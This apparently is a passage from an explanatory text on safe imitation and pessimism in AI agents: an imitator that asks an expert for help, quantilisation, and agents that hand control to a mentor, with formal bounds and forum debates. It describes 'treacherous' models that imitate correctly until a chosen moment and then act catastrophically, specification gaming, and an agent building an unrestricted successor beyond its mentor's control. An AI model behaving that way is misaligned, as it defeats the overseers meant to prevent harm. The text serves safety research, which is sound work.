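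The expert stays among the remaining models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the true model's starting weight. Setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of that weight makes this probability at least 99%. The guarantee requires the expert to be among the initial models, and the engineer has to estimate the unknown weight to choose $\alpha$ this way. Unlike the earlier theory of imitation learning, the guarantee doesn't require episodes that restart, so it covers tasks where a serious mistake can't be undone.

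### How many questions it would ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

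The general guarantee is far weaker than this result. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $A$ actions, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\mu)}+12\right)$$

The total is finite, so the questions become rarer over time. But with the restaurant example's settings and equal starting weights, the right-hand side is about $2\times10^{50}$.

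*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the method on the AI Alignment Forum, where the researcher Paul Christiano asked whether real problems might come close to the worst case. The difficult models predict the expert correctly until some chosen moment and then propose something catastrophic, like the altered programs in the theorem above. If each does this at a different moment, every question eliminates only one. Christiano thought it possible that the correct model takes 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one, in which case the treacherous models to be eliminated could have around $2^{100}$ times the correct model's weight.

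Cohen replied that most wrong models should make mistakes early, and many at the same time, so the first questions would eliminate large groups of them. Cohen also argued that a treacherous model should be longer than the correct one, because it has to work out what the expert would do and then decide when to deviate. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than the parts it uses, since a short program that searches for other programs can find and run a very long one.

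Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a rule for when an imitator should ask the expert about a yes-or-no decision. It assumes that the treacherous models hold at most $\varepsilon$ of the starting weight and the correct model at least $\delta$. The imitator can act if the models that predict yes outweigh those that predict no by more than $\varepsilon$, because the treacherous models can't then have decided the result, and otherwise it asks. Christiano agreed that this settles the matter for an expert who never acts at random, provided that the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ is reasonably small, but he thought there was a significant chance that it is $2^{100}$ or more. Nobody has a way to measure this ratio, so the dispute remains open.

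Asking for help has drawbacks even when it is rare. Someone has to be available for as long as the agent runs, and a car moving at full speed can't wait for an answer. Christiano also raised the possibility that many systems would stop to ask at the same moment.

There is still no practical version. An ensemble of networks could replace the list of models, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible model of the expert. Rudner and colleagues' results support that caution, since the ensembles they tested were still overconfident in some regions.

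### Limiting how much more likely any action can become

Quantilisation is an older proposal that doesn't need a new kind of clone. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents it as Jessica Taylor's error-tolerant alternative to maximising. The agent ranks the actions a demonstrator might take by their proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q=0.1$, it samples from the top tenth. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

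$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

where $D$ is the demonstrator's distribution. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ can diverge from $D$ by at most $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats. Compare it with an agent that may use those 2.3 nats however it likes. If the clone takes some disastrous action once in a million times, the quantiliser takes it at most once in 100,000 times, while the other agent could take it about one time in five. The clone's small errors therefore stay small under quantilisation.

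The limit applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilises separately at each of ten steps could make a sequence of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely, so it should rank whole episodes or policies instead.

A policy close to the clone can also exceed a cost limit that the clone meets. With $q=0.5$, the delivery robot's smoothed clone becomes a policy that takes the short cut on 70% of trips, and its expected cost doubles from 0.104 to 0.209.

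*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on the kind of error in the reward. If the proxy can only overestimate the true reward, and the overestimate averages at most $k$ over the demonstrations, a quantiliser's true reward is at most $k/q$ below its proxy score. No other strategy has a better guarantee in that case. If the proxy can also underestimate without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

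Carey tested quantilisation in three simulated tasks by training clones on the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. All the clones earned more true reward than agents that maximised the proxy, but only the strictest version on a hopping robot did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilisation did somewhat worse than imitation on a car task and a pinball game, even though the pinball game was the only task where the guarantee applied. Selecting a small fraction of the demonstrations also leaves little to learn from, since one per cent of the hopping robot's 3,835 demonstrations is about 38.

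### Making the agent expect the worst

More recent work applies the same caution to the agent's expectations about reward. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an ideal Bayesian agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which also considers it possible to receive $-L$, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its expected reward is at most

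$$(1-p)\cdot1+p\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)\,p$$

When the expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough.

The proof uses programs much like the ones that defeated the KL penalty. For every program that describes the environment, there is a slightly longer one that agrees with it until a new event occurs and then gives $-L$ forever. The agent can't rule these programs out, so simple unprecedented events make it hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

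$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant $C$, the agent will never be the first to cause event $E$. Only a mentor can do that. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, while it hands over control less and less often.

Each additional bit in the description of a disaster doubles the loss $L$ that the agent has to imagine, and the bound on the number of handovers for safety grows in proportion to $L$. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, including achievements beyond anything its mentors could do. The guarantee assumes that the mentors stay safe in whatever situation the agent hands them. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

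This agent can't be computed either, but *Safety cases for pessimism* outlines a version that engineers could try to train. An adversary learns a world model that predicts the lowest rewards it can while still fitting the agent's experience almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model. Allowing a worse fit makes the agent more cautious, much as a smaller $\alpha$ does for the imitator that asks for help. Both methods protect only against possibilities that their models can represent.
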